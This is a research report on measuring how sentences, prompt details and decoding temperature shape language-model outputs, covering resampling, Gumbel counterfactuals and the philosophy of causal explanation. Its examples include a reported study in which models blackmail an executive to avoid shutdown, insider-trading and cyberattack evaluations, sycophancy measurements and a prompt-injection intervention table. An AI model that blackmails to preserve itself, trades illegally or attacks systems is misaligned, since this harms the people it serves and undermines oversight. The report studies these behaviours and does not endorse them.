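To measure the effect of one sentence in a model's written reasoning, researchers keep the reasoning up to that point, have the model continue many times with and without the sentence, and compare the final answers.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model at T = 0.6. They took one correct and one incorrect chain of reasoning for each of ten difficult mathematics problems. The chains averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model could replace it. They discarded replacements with a similar meaning and measured how much the distribution of final answers changed.

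Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model was on course to answer 20, because each base-16 digit usually takes four binary digits. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of continuations that reached the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. A simpler test, which makes the model answer immediately after each sentence, did not detect the importance of sentence 13 because the model had not yet done the calculation.

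*Thought Branches* used the method to examine self-preservation as a possible motive for blackmail. In the scenario, a model working as an email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models then blackmail him, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers took 20 chains that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 continuations per sentence at T = 0.7.

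A model can repeat an idea after it is removed, so the researchers resampled until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the chain. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed the outcome. The average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of outcomes with and without these statements was 0.001 to 0.003, where zero means no difference. By Pinsker's inequality, this means the share of runs with any given outcome changed by at most about two to four percentage points on average. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had larger effects.

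This is evidence that the model's statements about survival do not explain the blackmail. It is weaker evidence against self-preservation itself, because the threat of shutdown stayed in the prompt throughout and could have influenced the model even if the model never mentioned survival. The researchers call the result a null finding and do not treat it as definitive.

The way researchers edit the reasoning also affects the result. When they inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern, the blackmail rate changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten sentence may fit the context so badly that it has little effect on the model's output, so a tester could wrongly conclude that ethical considerations have no influence.

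In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview candidates whose résumés were identical except for the name, which was associated with a particular gender and ethnicity. The researchers grouped similar sentences in the model's reasoning and compared how often each group appeared for different candidates. On average, these differences statistically accounted for 77.5% of the gap in interview decisions between Black female and White male names, although the link was significant for only five of the eight résumés. The name appeared to affect decisions by changing which points the model raised, such as whether it described the candidate as overqualified.

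These studies deliberately used prompts with uncertain outcomes. Bogdan and colleagues kept problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time, and the eight résumé prompts led to an interview in 46% of runs on average. The refusal curve from the two-token example is steepest in this range, so small influences are easiest to detect there. Different prompts would have qualified at another temperature. Under greedy decoding, no prompt would have qualified, and all 100 continuations from a given point would have been identical.

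### Changing both at once

To learn whether a consideration matters equally at different temperatures, a researcher needs the outcome rate with and without it at each temperature. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) contains a table with this layout, although the researchers changed the inside of the model and left its prompt alone. They studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page. They intervened on one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and measured how often 300 attacks succeeded:

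| Decoding setting | Success without intervention | Success with intervention | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% | 26.0% | -20.0 |
| T = 0.3, top-p 0.90 | 48.4% | 27.5% | -20.9 |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 52.1% | 29.8% | -22.3 |

In this case, greedy decoding and sampling gave nearly the same result. But the figures combine 300 different attacks, and the effect on any single attack could still depend on the decoding setting.

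No published study appears to provide a full table of this kind for a consideration in a single prompt. The company names in the Aithos follow-up would be a good place to start, because the results at T = 0.7 are already known. If Llama's decision came down to one choice between two tokens, the formula would predict the other columns, ignoring top-p:

| Company name | Greedy (predicted) | T = 0.3 (predicted) | T = 0.7 (measured) | T = 1 (predicted) |
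|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Asset Management | 100% | 99% | 88.3% | 80% |
| WhiteStone Inc | 100% | 95% | 77.3% | 70% |
| Granite Capital | 100% | 57% | 53.0% | 52% |
| Meridian Partners | 0% | 34% | 43.0% | 45% |

The simple formula predicts that changing Phoenix to Granite would make no difference under greedy decoding, even though that change lowered the measured violation rate by 35 points at T = 0.7. It also predicts that changing Granite to Meridian would reverse the greedy decision, although that change lowered the measured rate by only 10 points. These predictions could be badly wrong, because the real decision probably involves many tokens. Running the experiment would show how accurate the formula is.

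A tester would need about 800 runs in each of the four cells to detect a 10-point difference between a name's effect at one temperature and its effect at another. With 300 runs per cell, as in the follow-up, the test could detect a difference of about 16 points. That would be enough to detect the 30-point change that the formula predicts, with the gap between Phoenix and Meridian shrinking from 65 points at T = 0.3 to 35 at T = 1.

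Several studies come close to this design:

- *SPINE* recorded results after 5 and 25 turns of pressure at four temperatures. The extra 20 turns raised the collapse rate by 40, 48, 42 and 44 points at T = 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 1. With 100 conversations at each temperature, these differences could easily be chance. There was no comparison with 20 turns of neutral conversation, so some of the increase might have happened without pressure.
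- *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) tested five models' responses to user pressure and to evidence under greedy decoding, then repeated the comparison with sampling. The main score never differed by more than four points. The researchers had selected the questions using greedy decoding, and an average over many questions can hide opposite changes in individual ones.
- *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities* (2026) made small changes to programming requests at T = 0 and T = 0.8. At both temperatures, some changes affected whether the code worked or was secure. The overall pattern was similar, which still allows a particular change to matter at only one of the two temperatures.
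- *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) simulated consumers choosing between brands. Temperatures above 1 made the brands' market shares more equal, but the researchers varied the temperature at only one price. A second price would have shown whether the model responds less to price at high temperatures.

Averaging results over different prompting techniques can hide an effect of temperature. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes an earlier study by Renze and Guven on these grounds. That study found no significant difference in accuracy between T = 0 and T = 1, but it averaged over five prompting techniques, so it could have missed one that helped at one temperature and hurt at another. Measured sycophancy also depends on experimental settings. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested eleven leading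 models and found that their ranking under an opposing opinion was almost unrelated to their ranking under a bare challenge. The paper concludes that a sycophancy rate can't be interpreted apart from the settings that produced it.

The rise in DeepSeek's violations at higher temperatures has at least three possible explanations. The warning about management may have lost influence, the prospect of saving the company may have gained influence, or the added randomness may have moved the rate towards the middle without changing the relative importance of either. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it did not use a crossed design, in which the warning and the threat of bankruptcy would also be removed at each temperature. Self-preservation statements had a small effect at T = 0.7, but they could have a larger one under greedy decoding, where a two-point shift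 is enough to reverse a near-tie.

When the answer is a single token, a researcher can fill in the table by reading the probabilities directly, as Siegel and colleagues did. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measures the gap in log-probability between a model's own answer and the answer a user suggests, with and without the suggestion. The two-token formula then gives the rates at any temperature. For example, if the suggestion narrowed the gap from 2 to 0.5 and no other answer were possible, the model would adopt the user's answer about 26 percentage points more often at T = 1 and 25 points more often at T = 0.5. The suggestion would have no effect under greedy decoding.

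This shortcut fails when the model reasons before it answers. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* points out that temperature also affects the earlier tokens on which the answer depends. Researchers therefore have to generate new chains of reasoning at every temperature, both with and without the consideration.

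## What would the model have done without the consideration?

Suppose a user asks how to make fireworks and mentions holding a fireworks licence. At T = 1 the model complies 80% of the time. If the user leaves out the licence, it complies 60% of the time, so mentioning the licence raises compliance by 20 percentage points. On this occasion the model complied. Would it have refused if the user had not mentioned the licence?

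The question is about one reply, and nobody can go back and send the other prompt on the same occasion, so the two rates alone can't answer it. Researchers have proposed two ways to answer it. A fixed-noise counterfactual is what the model would have said to the changed prompt with the same random draws, and a fresh-sampling counterfactual is what it might have said with new ones. In this example, a common version of the first method gives a 25% chance that the model would have refused, and the second gives 40%. Under greedy decoding the chance is zero, because "comply" is the more probable choice with or without the licence.

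### Holding the random draws fixed

To keep the draws the same while the prompt changes, we need a description of sampling that separates the randomness from the model's probabilities. The Gumbel-max method provides one. For every token in the vocabulary, the decoder draws a random number g from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It then picks the token with the highest total of logit and scaled noise:

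$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(z_i + T g_i)$$

A computer can produce each g from a random number u between 0 and 1 by calculating -ln(-ln u). *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) restates the standard proof that sampling with this noise picks each token with the same probability as the softmax formula. The noise has less effect as the temperature falls. At T = 0 only the logits remain, and the method becomes greedy decoding.

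To apply this to the fireworks prompt, suppose again that the reply opens with either "Sure" or "Sorry" and that the opening settles the outcome. The logit of "Sure" exceeds that of "Sorry" by 1.39 with the licence and 0.41 without it. The model complies unless the noise favours "Sorry" by more than the gap. There are three possibilities:

- In 60% of draws, the noise favours "Sorry" by less than 0.41, or favours "Sure". The model complies with or without the licence.
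- In 20%, the noise favours "Sorry" by between 0.41 and 1.39. The model complies only if the user mentions the licence.
- In 20%, the noise favours "Sorry" by more than 1.39. The model refuses either way.

We know the model complied, which rules out the last group. The licence made the difference in 20 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 25%. If the operator had recorded the noise, we could tell which of the first two groups the reply belonged to, and the answer would be yes or no instead of a probability.

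Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, developed a way to record the noise with little overhead. Their program stores the state of the random number generator at each token and later uses it to recreate the noise. In their experiments, they changed a word partway through a reply and had the model continue from there. Restarting the generator from its original seed would have given the tokens after the change the draws that belonged to the start of the reply.

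The researchers asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a short fantasy story at T = 0.9. It wrote about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island but loses everything when she reaches for its treasure. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words with new random draws, but with the original draws it stayed the same for two sentences before moving to a happy ending, in which Maeve wishes for her lost love and he returns. When they instead deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words of the story changed.

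Because the noise was the same, the new name must account for the different ending under this sampler. A researcher would need to generate many stories with each name to find out whether the model generally gives captains called Maeve happier endings.

The method can also reveal effects that don't show up in averages. In another experiment, the same model invented census records for 114 people. The median income was the same for men and women. But when the researchers changed a person's sex and kept the random noise the same, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose.

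Ravfogel and colleagues dealt with the case where nobody recorded the noise. Their algorithm uses the model's logits to work out which noise values could have produced the observed text, then samples from those. They used it to compare models before and after an edit, but the same calculation works for a changed prompt. One edit made GPT2-XL, an older small model, place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. The original model had written that the museum was established in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre. With the same inferred noise, the edited model wrote that it was established in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian, so the edit had also changed the date and the founder.

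Fixed noise becomes less useful once the two texts are no longer aligned. Both methods attach noise to a position in the text, such as the twentieth token. If the new reply contains one extra word early on, the draw that helped choose a verb in the original may help choose a noun in the new one. In a long chain of reasoning, the comparison after that point may be little better than one with new draws.

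### The sampler affects the answer

The 25% figure depends on both the model's probabilities and how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Samplers that do this differently can still produce identical outcome rates.

Aboulalaâ pictures sampling as throwing a dart at a line. Suppose the decoder always puts "Sure" on the left, where it covers the first 80% of the line when the user mentions the licence and the first 60% otherwise. A dart that lands between 60% and 80% produces compliance only when the user mentions the licence. These are a quarter of the darts that produce compliance when the licence is mentioned, so the answer is again 25%. Now suppose the decoder puts "Sure" on the right whenever the user does not mention a licence, so that it covers the last 60% of the line. A dart that lands in the first 40% then produces compliance when the licence is mentioned and refusal when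 it is not. These are half of the darts that produce compliance when the licence is mentioned, so the answer is 50%.

The table compares these cases with independent draws, which is what fresh sampling amounts to:

| What a draw produces | Gumbel noise | Independent draws | Reversed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance either way | 60% | 48% | 40% |
| Compliance only with the licence | 20% | 32% | 40% |
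| Compliance only without it | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| Refusal either way | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Chance of refusal without the licence, given that the model complied with it | 25% | 40% | 50% |

Any sampler that keeps the rates at 80% and 60% must give a figure between 25% and 50%. No number of ordinary runs can narrow this range, because all the samplers in the table would give the same results in those runs.

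Beckers (2026) uses the same four types of draw in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* to argue that such probabilities are entirely unbounded. That is true only for some rates. If the model complied 30% of the time with the licence and 40% without it, any answer from 0% to 100% would be possible. If the rates were 80% and 60% instead, the range would be wide but limited.

Ravfogel and colleagues accept that they have to choose a sampling mechanism. They defend the Gumbel version partly by precedent, since psychologists and economists have long modelled choices as a fixed score plus random noise. Chatzi and colleagues defend it by a property called counterfactual stability. If the model chose token A, a change to the prompt should not make it choose B unless the change raised B's probability relative to A's. In their example, the model picks A when the probabilities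 are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If an edit raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, the model should still pick A.

This seems reasonable, since it would be odd to say that the model would have switched to B because B became less likely. In the fireworks example, a deterministic sampler that always satisfies the rule must give 25%. Removing the licence makes refusal more likely, so any draw that produced a refusal with the licence must still produce one without it.

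But with three or more tokens, stability no longer determines the answer. Beckers takes an example from Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti. Suppose the model opens a reply with "Well", "Sure" or "Sorry", with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and picks "Sure". A changed prompt would make these probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Fresh sampling gives a 60% chance of "Sorry", while Gumbel noise gives 65%. Both respect stability. Beckers argues that nothing in the original reply justifies the extra five percentage points, which come only from the choice of sampler.

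The choice of sampler also matters in practice. Chatzi and colleagues repeated an experiment with a sampler that works like the dart and does not guarantee stability. Its fixed-noise replies were closer to the originals than fresh replies were, but not as close as fixed-noise replies made with Gumbel noise. Top-p and top-k can also break the guarantee, but when the researchers used them, fixed-noise replies were still closer to the originals than fresh ones.

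### Running the changed prompt again

Beckers proposes dropping the noise. If we treat the model as truly random, its next token is itself the chance event, and there is no separate noise to hold fixed. We learn from the actual reply only that this prompt led to these tokens. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so that information doesn't carry over once the prompt changes. Beckers proves that the counterfactual probabilities are then the ordinary probabilities for the changed prompt. A tester can therefore find out what the model might have said without the licence by deleting it from the prompt and running the model again.

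This has the practical advantage of working for any model that accepts prompts, including commercial models whose operators do not reveal the sampler or the noise.

Beckers also argues that it fits what people mean by a language model. Real computers produce the draws with a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic program that starts from a value called a seed, which may come from something like the time of day. Suppose a model uses the time as its seed and answers a prompt on Tuesday. If we take the machine literally, the most likely output for a different prompt could depend on whether we imagine sending it on Tuesday or Wednesday. The day has nothing to do with the question, so Beckers concludes that the literal reading is useful only for one exact implementation.

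The argument is strong against literal replays. A user who left out the licence would have finished typing a few seconds earlier, so a time-based seed would have been different anyway. The argument is weaker against the Gumbel method, which keeps the noise the same by stipulation, regardless of what the clock would have shown. Beckers objects that researchers using this method replace a model's sampler with their own and assume that they still have the same model.

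A betting puzzle shows why people might want to keep the noise fixed. You bet on heads while a fair coin is in the air, and it lands tails. Ahmed calls this a Morgenbesser case in *Out of the Closet*. Would you have won if you had bet on tails? Many people say yes, because your bet had no influence on the coin. Similarly, the prompt does not influence the noise in a sampler that draws Gumbel noise. In Beckers's model, however, there is no coin apart from the token, and the prompt does influence the token's probability. The betting intuition therefore supports fixed noise only for samplers that draw noise separately.

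Fresh sampling has its own drawback. Suppose that instead of deleting the licence, the tester adds a full stop that leaves every probability unchanged. Fresh sampling still gives a 20% chance that the model would have refused, while Gumbel noise gives zero. Beckers describes a more extreme case, in which 1,000 outputs are equally likely both before and after the change. The model then has a 0.1% chance of repeating its original output under fresh sampling, but is certain to repeat it under stability.

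The 40% in the licence example therefore does not measure the influence of the licence. Half of it is the 20% chance of refusal that the original prompt already had. Raising the temperature makes this clearer. The table keeps the logits of the licence example fixed and changes only T:

| Decoding setting | Complies with licence | Complies without it | Would have refused: fresh sampling | Would have refused: Gumbel noise |
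|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| T = 0.1 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| T = 0.5 | 94.1% | 69.2% | 30.8% | 26.4% |
| T = 1 | 80.0% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| T = 2 | 66.7% | 55.1% | 44.9% | 17.4% |

The two methods agree at low temperatures because there is little randomness to hold fixed. As the temperature T grows without limit, the licence loses its effect, and the fresh-sampling figure approaches 50% while the fixed-noise figure approaches zero.

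Beckers accepts that keeping close to the actual output is useful for some purposes. A user may want to change one word of a story and keep the rest, and researchers can compare models with fewer samples if the models share their noise. But favouring outputs close to the original would make it harder to find small changes to a prompt that produce a very different answer.

To allow for both, Beckers suggests starting from fresh sampling and excluding any outcomes that a particular purpose rules out. One version excludes outcomes that would violate stability. This avoids choosing a sampler, but the resulting probabilities can average to the wrong rate. In the licence example, the chance that the model would refuse without the licence is 40% if it originally complied and 100% if it originally refused. The model originally complied in 80% of runs and refused in 20%, so the average is 52%, while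 the true rate is 40%. Fresh sampling and Gumbel noise both average to the true rate, so Beckers's stable version is better suited to selecting useful examples than to estimating what would have happened.

### Can a consideration explain an output that it only made more likely?

Even if we don't know what the model would have done without the licence, we might say that the licence explains the reply because it made compliance more likely. Lewis (1986) defends a view of this kind in *Postscripts to "Causation"*. He says that, for chance events, one event causes another if the second would have been much less probable without the first.

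One event can cause another without making it likely. Suppose someone connects a bomb to a device that sets it off at random with a low probability, and the bomb explodes. Lewis says that connecting the bomb caused the explosion, because the explosion would have been far less likely otherwise. In the same way, a consideration could cause a refusal that happens in only 5% of runs, if the refusal would have been far less likely without it.

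Lewis then considers an objection about an event that had an 88% chance with the cause and would have had a 3% chance without it. A critic might say that the event probably would not have happened without the cause, but might have happened anyway, in which case the supposed cause did nothing. The critic would call this "a probable case of plain causation", whereas Lewis thinks it is definitely causation, but of a probabilistic kind. He replies that the critic assumes a hidden fact about what would have happened without the cause, and that no such fact exists if the event was truly a matter of chance.

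Lewis concedes that the critic is right about what he calls counterfeit chance, where tiny details that nobody could discover in advance settle the outcome. A model that runs on a pseudo-random number generator is a case of counterfeit chance. The generator's state settles each token, and we can ask what the same state would have produced with another prompt. Lewis's argument therefore supports fixed-noise counterfactuals for an actual machine and fresh sampling for the idealized, truly random model that Beckers describes.

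His test is also strict, because "very much less" means less by a large factor, and his examples use a factor of ten. The licence raised compliance from 60% to 80%, a factor of only 1.33, so it probably does not count as a cause by his test. Other philosophers require less. On a view that Papineau (1985) describes, smoking can explain a person's lung cancer if it made the cancer more probable.

As in the removal test, the comparison depends on what replaces the consideration. Hitchcock gives the example of a golfer who slices a shot that still goes in. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely than a clean hit would have, but more likely than if the golfer had not swung.

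### Why this output and not the other?

On Lewis's account in *Causal Explanation*, "Why did the model comply?" and "Why did it comply rather than refuse?" are different questions. He holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causes, but explaining why it happened rather than an alternative requires information that would not have applied to the alternative. He visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University invited him. His liking for cool weather and trains was also a cause of the visit, but it would equally have been a cause of going to the other places.

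If the model is truly chancy, the prompt and probabilities would have been the same had it refused. For this kind of reason, Lewis holds that a chance event can have causes, but that no causal explanation can show why it happened rather than not. The licence might help explain why the model complied, but could not explain why it complied rather than refused.

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls this an untenable compromise. If we can explain chance events at all, he argues, we can also explain why one happened rather than another. His test is to assume that one or the other of the two outcomes occurred and ask whether the factor changes the probability of each. The licence passes this test because it changes the chance of compliance.

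In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses*, Sober (2020) objects that this test is too easy to pass. A factor that changes the probability of one outcome also changes that of the other, so the test does not require the factor to favour what happened. Sober adds the condition that the causes we cite must make the actual outcome more probable than the alternative. Suppose someone draws a green ball at random from an urn with 20% green balls and 80% red. The contents of the urn explain why the ball was green rather than purple, but not why it was green rather than red.

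The three tests disagree about the examples in this report. The table uses the rates at T = 1, and applies Sober's condition to the whole prompt:

| Output | Rate without → with the consideration | Lewis: very much more probable? | Hitchcock: probability changed? | Sober: more probable than the alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, licence mentioned | 60% → 80% | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
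| Refused to explain sparklers, child mentioned | 4.7% → 45.0% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Refused to explain fireworks, child mentioned | 47.5% → 52.5% | No | Yes | Yes |

In the sparklers case, mentioning the child made a refusal almost ten times as likely, but the model was still more likely to comply. On Sober's view, the prompt cannot explain why the model refused instead of complying, even though it seems natural to say that it refused because of the child.

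In a choice between two tokens, Sober's condition holds exactly when the sampled token is also the greedy one, so the result is the same at every temperature above zero. Lewis's test does depend on temperature. At T = 2, the child raises the refusal rate for sparklers from 18.2% to 47.5%, a factor of only 2.6.

The choice of alternative can matter as much as the choice of test. Hitchcock's later *Contrastive Explanation* (2012) uses the example of Adam eating the apple because he was hungry. His hunger may explain why he ate the apple rather than giving it back to Eve, but not why he ate the apple rather than the pear. Similarly, the mention of a child in a prompt may explain why a model refused rather than giving instructions, but not why the refusal began with "Sorry" rather than "Unfortunately".

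The same disagreement arises over human choices. Elzein (2018), in *The demand for contrastive explanations*, discusses the argument that people are morally responsible only for choices that have contrastive explanations. On that view, if undetermined choices have none, nobody could be responsible for them. Percival (1999), in *The Explanation of Chance Events*, argues for a middle position, that a chance event can have a real explanation and still, in one sense, happen for no reason.

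I would not expect the philosophers to settle which test is correct for language models.

### Claims about one output and claims about a tendency

A tester who measures outcome rates at a stated decoding setting can establish that mentioning the licence tends to make the model more likely to comply, without knowing how the sampler works. Saying that the model complied this time because the licence made compliance more likely applies the same tendency to one reply. This requires no further experiment, only a view about whether raising the chance of an event is enough to explain it.

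"This reply would have been a refusal without the licence" is a claim about one output. To establish it, a tester needs the sampler and either the recorded noise or an estimate of it. Commercial services do not usually provide these. Even if they did, the answer would apply only to that reply and that sampler.

When a consideration has a large effect, the outcome rates alone can narrow the probability that the model would have acted differently without it to a fairly small range. For example, in a run of Henselmans and Prinzhorn's insider-trading test where Llama made the illegal trade for Phoenix Asset Management, the chance that it would not have made the trade for Meridian Partners is between 51% and 65%, whatever the sampler. This range assumes that the true rates of illegal trading equal the measured ones, 88.3% for Phoenix and 43.0% for Meridian. The calculation uses only the rates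 of the final outcome, so it works however many tokens the model wrote before reaching that outcome.

In the cyberattack replay by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 held back in 22 runs after they added the "DO NOT ATTACK" section. We can give a firmer answer for these runs. If the true attack rate without that section was 100%, the model would have attacked in each of them without it, whether we keep the same sampling noise or draw it again.

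## Does any one setting reveal a model's reasons?

If the effect of a consideration changes with the decoding setting, there is no good enough reason to treat one setting as showing the model's real reasons and the others as distorting them. There is some case for choosing greedy decoding, sampling at T = 1 without top-p or top-k, or taking the most common answer over many runs, and each helps answer a useful question about the model.

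### Greedy decoding

The best argument for greedy decoding is that it avoids the choice of a temperature. The most probable token at a given position is the same at every temperature, so a tester who always takes it seems to learn the model's most likely response.

Greedy decoding can also bring out things that sampling rarely shows. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%, or about one exact copy in 1,000 attempts. They later found that greedy decoding often produces a near-exact copy of such a passage on the first attempt. One greedy run can therefore be enough to show that the weights contain a text.

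The greedy reply, however, is a poor guide to what the model usually writes. Karan and Du showed that it may not even be the most probable reply. Some decoders search for the most probable reply by extending several partial replies at once, but Aboulalaâ points out that the most probable text is also untypical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence includes about ten tails. Similarly, a reply that takes the most predictable token at every step tends to be unusually flat and repetitive.

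The most probable token also does not always belong to the most probable kind of answer, as the example with four ways to refuse showed. "What the model most favours" could mean either one, and greedy decoding finds only the token.

### Rounding errors at T = 0

Greedy decoding is also less repeatable than it looks. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the rounding loses the 0.1, while subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

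A model calculates its logits by adding up long lists of numbers. A server usually processes several users' requests together as a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software splits up these sums. The last digits of the logits therefore depend on how busy the server is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) identified this as the main reason commercial services give different outputs to the same prompt at T = 0. The company found that the calculations a model uses to produce text give identical results whenever the whole batch is the same, which counts against the common explanation that outputs vary because parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order.

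Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at T = 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the company switched to software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

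Rounding errors this small can change the greedy token only when two tokens are almost tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) compared a small Qwen model's top tokens when it processed a text alone with those when it processed the same text in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, and the logit gap was below 0.05 at all 62.

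That test used the float16 number format. In bfloat16, a coarser format that is common in deployment, batching typically shifted the gap by about 0.08, and by more than 0.375 at one position in 1,000. In the fireworks example, mentioning the child moved the gap from -0.1 to +0.1. Under greedy decoding, rounding errors in bfloat16 could therefore turn the refusal back into compliance with the child still in the prompt. At T = 1, a shift of 0.08 would change the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

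Such a change is more likely in a longer reply. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed the greedy token at 0.3–1.3% of steps in five models. They measured a rate of 0.48% for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems. At that rate, if the changes were independent, about nine in ten 500-token replies would contain at least one. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that 53.8% of replies to school mathematics problems differed somewhere when the model ran them in a batch of 32 instead of alone.

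Repeating the greedy run a few times may not expose the problem. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt alone and in four different batches. Only the batch of eight gave a different output, starting at token 58. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's tests, texts of 384 tokens showed rounding differences at more than half of the positions in batches of 8 and 16, but none in a batch of 32. Texts of 512 tokens showed none at any of these batch sizes. In the removal test, deleting a sentence shortens the prompt, so it may change the rounding as well as the content. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that greedy results also vary with the type and number of processors, and vary more for reasoning models.

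Engineers can remove most of this variation, but doing so slows the model down. Thinking Machines' improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changes in the leading token when they used float32, a more precise format that needs about twice the memory. These measures make the result repeatable, but if two tokens are almost tied, the winner may still depend on the order of addition that the engineers happened to choose.

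### Sampling at T = 1

The case for T = 1 comes from a debate about confidence. Researchers often estimate a model's confidence from how consistently it answers. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 runs when asked who directed *Fight Club*, they infer that it is about 95% confident.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, object that a model's degrees of confidence, if it has any, must be in its weights, whereas the user chooses the temperature. Suppose the answer depends on one choice between two tokens. If the model picks one of them 95% of the time at T = 1, it would pick the same one 99.7% of the time at T = 0.5 and 81% of the time at T = 2. The model's weights are the same each time, so the rate at an arbitrarily chosen temperature cannot reliably measure its confidence.

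Keeling and Street then consider a reply to their own objection. The temperature used in training, typically T = 1, may not be arbitrary. A model first learns by predicting the next token of existing text, and training adjusts its weights to make the predicted probabilities more accurate. At the training temperature, the output probabilities are the estimates that this process produced, while other temperatures distort those estimates.

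The same reasoning applies to top-p. Setting p close to 0 would make almost any model look consistent, while p = 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. Keeling and Street conclude that T = 1 with p = 1 avoids the distortion. They add that there is still no positive account of why answer rates should reflect a model's confidence, even at this setting.

Aboulalaâ gives a related argument for this setting. Only unadjusted sampling draws texts with exactly the probabilities the trained model assigns to them, so it is the right choice for studying those probabilities. The number 1 has no special significance, because if developers had divided every logit by 2 throughout training, the weights would have adjusted to compensate, and T = 2 would now reproduce the learned probabilities.

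Keeling and Street write only about degrees of belief, and their argument applies only partly to reasons. A person can be 95% confident of something without saying anything, so it makes sense to ask whether a measurement distorts an existing confidence. A reason attribution, however, explains an output, which doesn't exist until the decoder has picked some tokens. If the child in the prompt leads to a refusal more often at one temperature than at another, the temperature is part of what produces the refusals, and it is not clear what it would be distorting.

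The closest equivalent to a degree of confidence in the weights is the change in the logit gap. Mentioning the child raises the fireworks gap by 0.2 whatever the temperature. But a tester does not need T = 1 to measure this. In a choice between two tokens, the gap follows from the refusal rate p at any positive temperature:

$$d = T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

No such conversion exists for replies of many tokens. For these replies, T = 1 without truncation has an advantage because it is the only setting at which the rate of an outcome equals the probability that the trained model assigns to it.

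Even so, people who ask about a model's reasons may want to know something other than this probability. For a model trained only to predict text, the effect at T = 1 of mentioning a child largely describes the people who wrote the training text, because it estimates how much more often refusals follow such requests in that text when the request mentions a child.

### Which training temperature?

Most chatbots go through further training by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies (called rollouts), a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers choose the temperature for the rollouts, and it is not always 1.

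In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe two stages of reinforcement learning for one model. They sampled rollouts at T = 1 in the first stage and at T = 0.7 in the second, where higher temperatures produced incoherent text. They used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps.

We could use the temperature from the last training stage, because that stage produced the final weights. Or we could use the temperature from the stage that most shaped the behaviour in question, which might mean testing R1's refusals at T = 0.7 and its mathematics at T = 1. Keeling and Street's argument gives no reason to prefer either rule. In the simple examples, the choice between 0.7 and 1 makes little difference. Mentioning the child raises the refusal rate for fireworks by 7.1 points at T = 0.7 and 5.0 at T = 1, and for sparklers by 41.5 and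 40.3 points. The difference could be larger in long replies.

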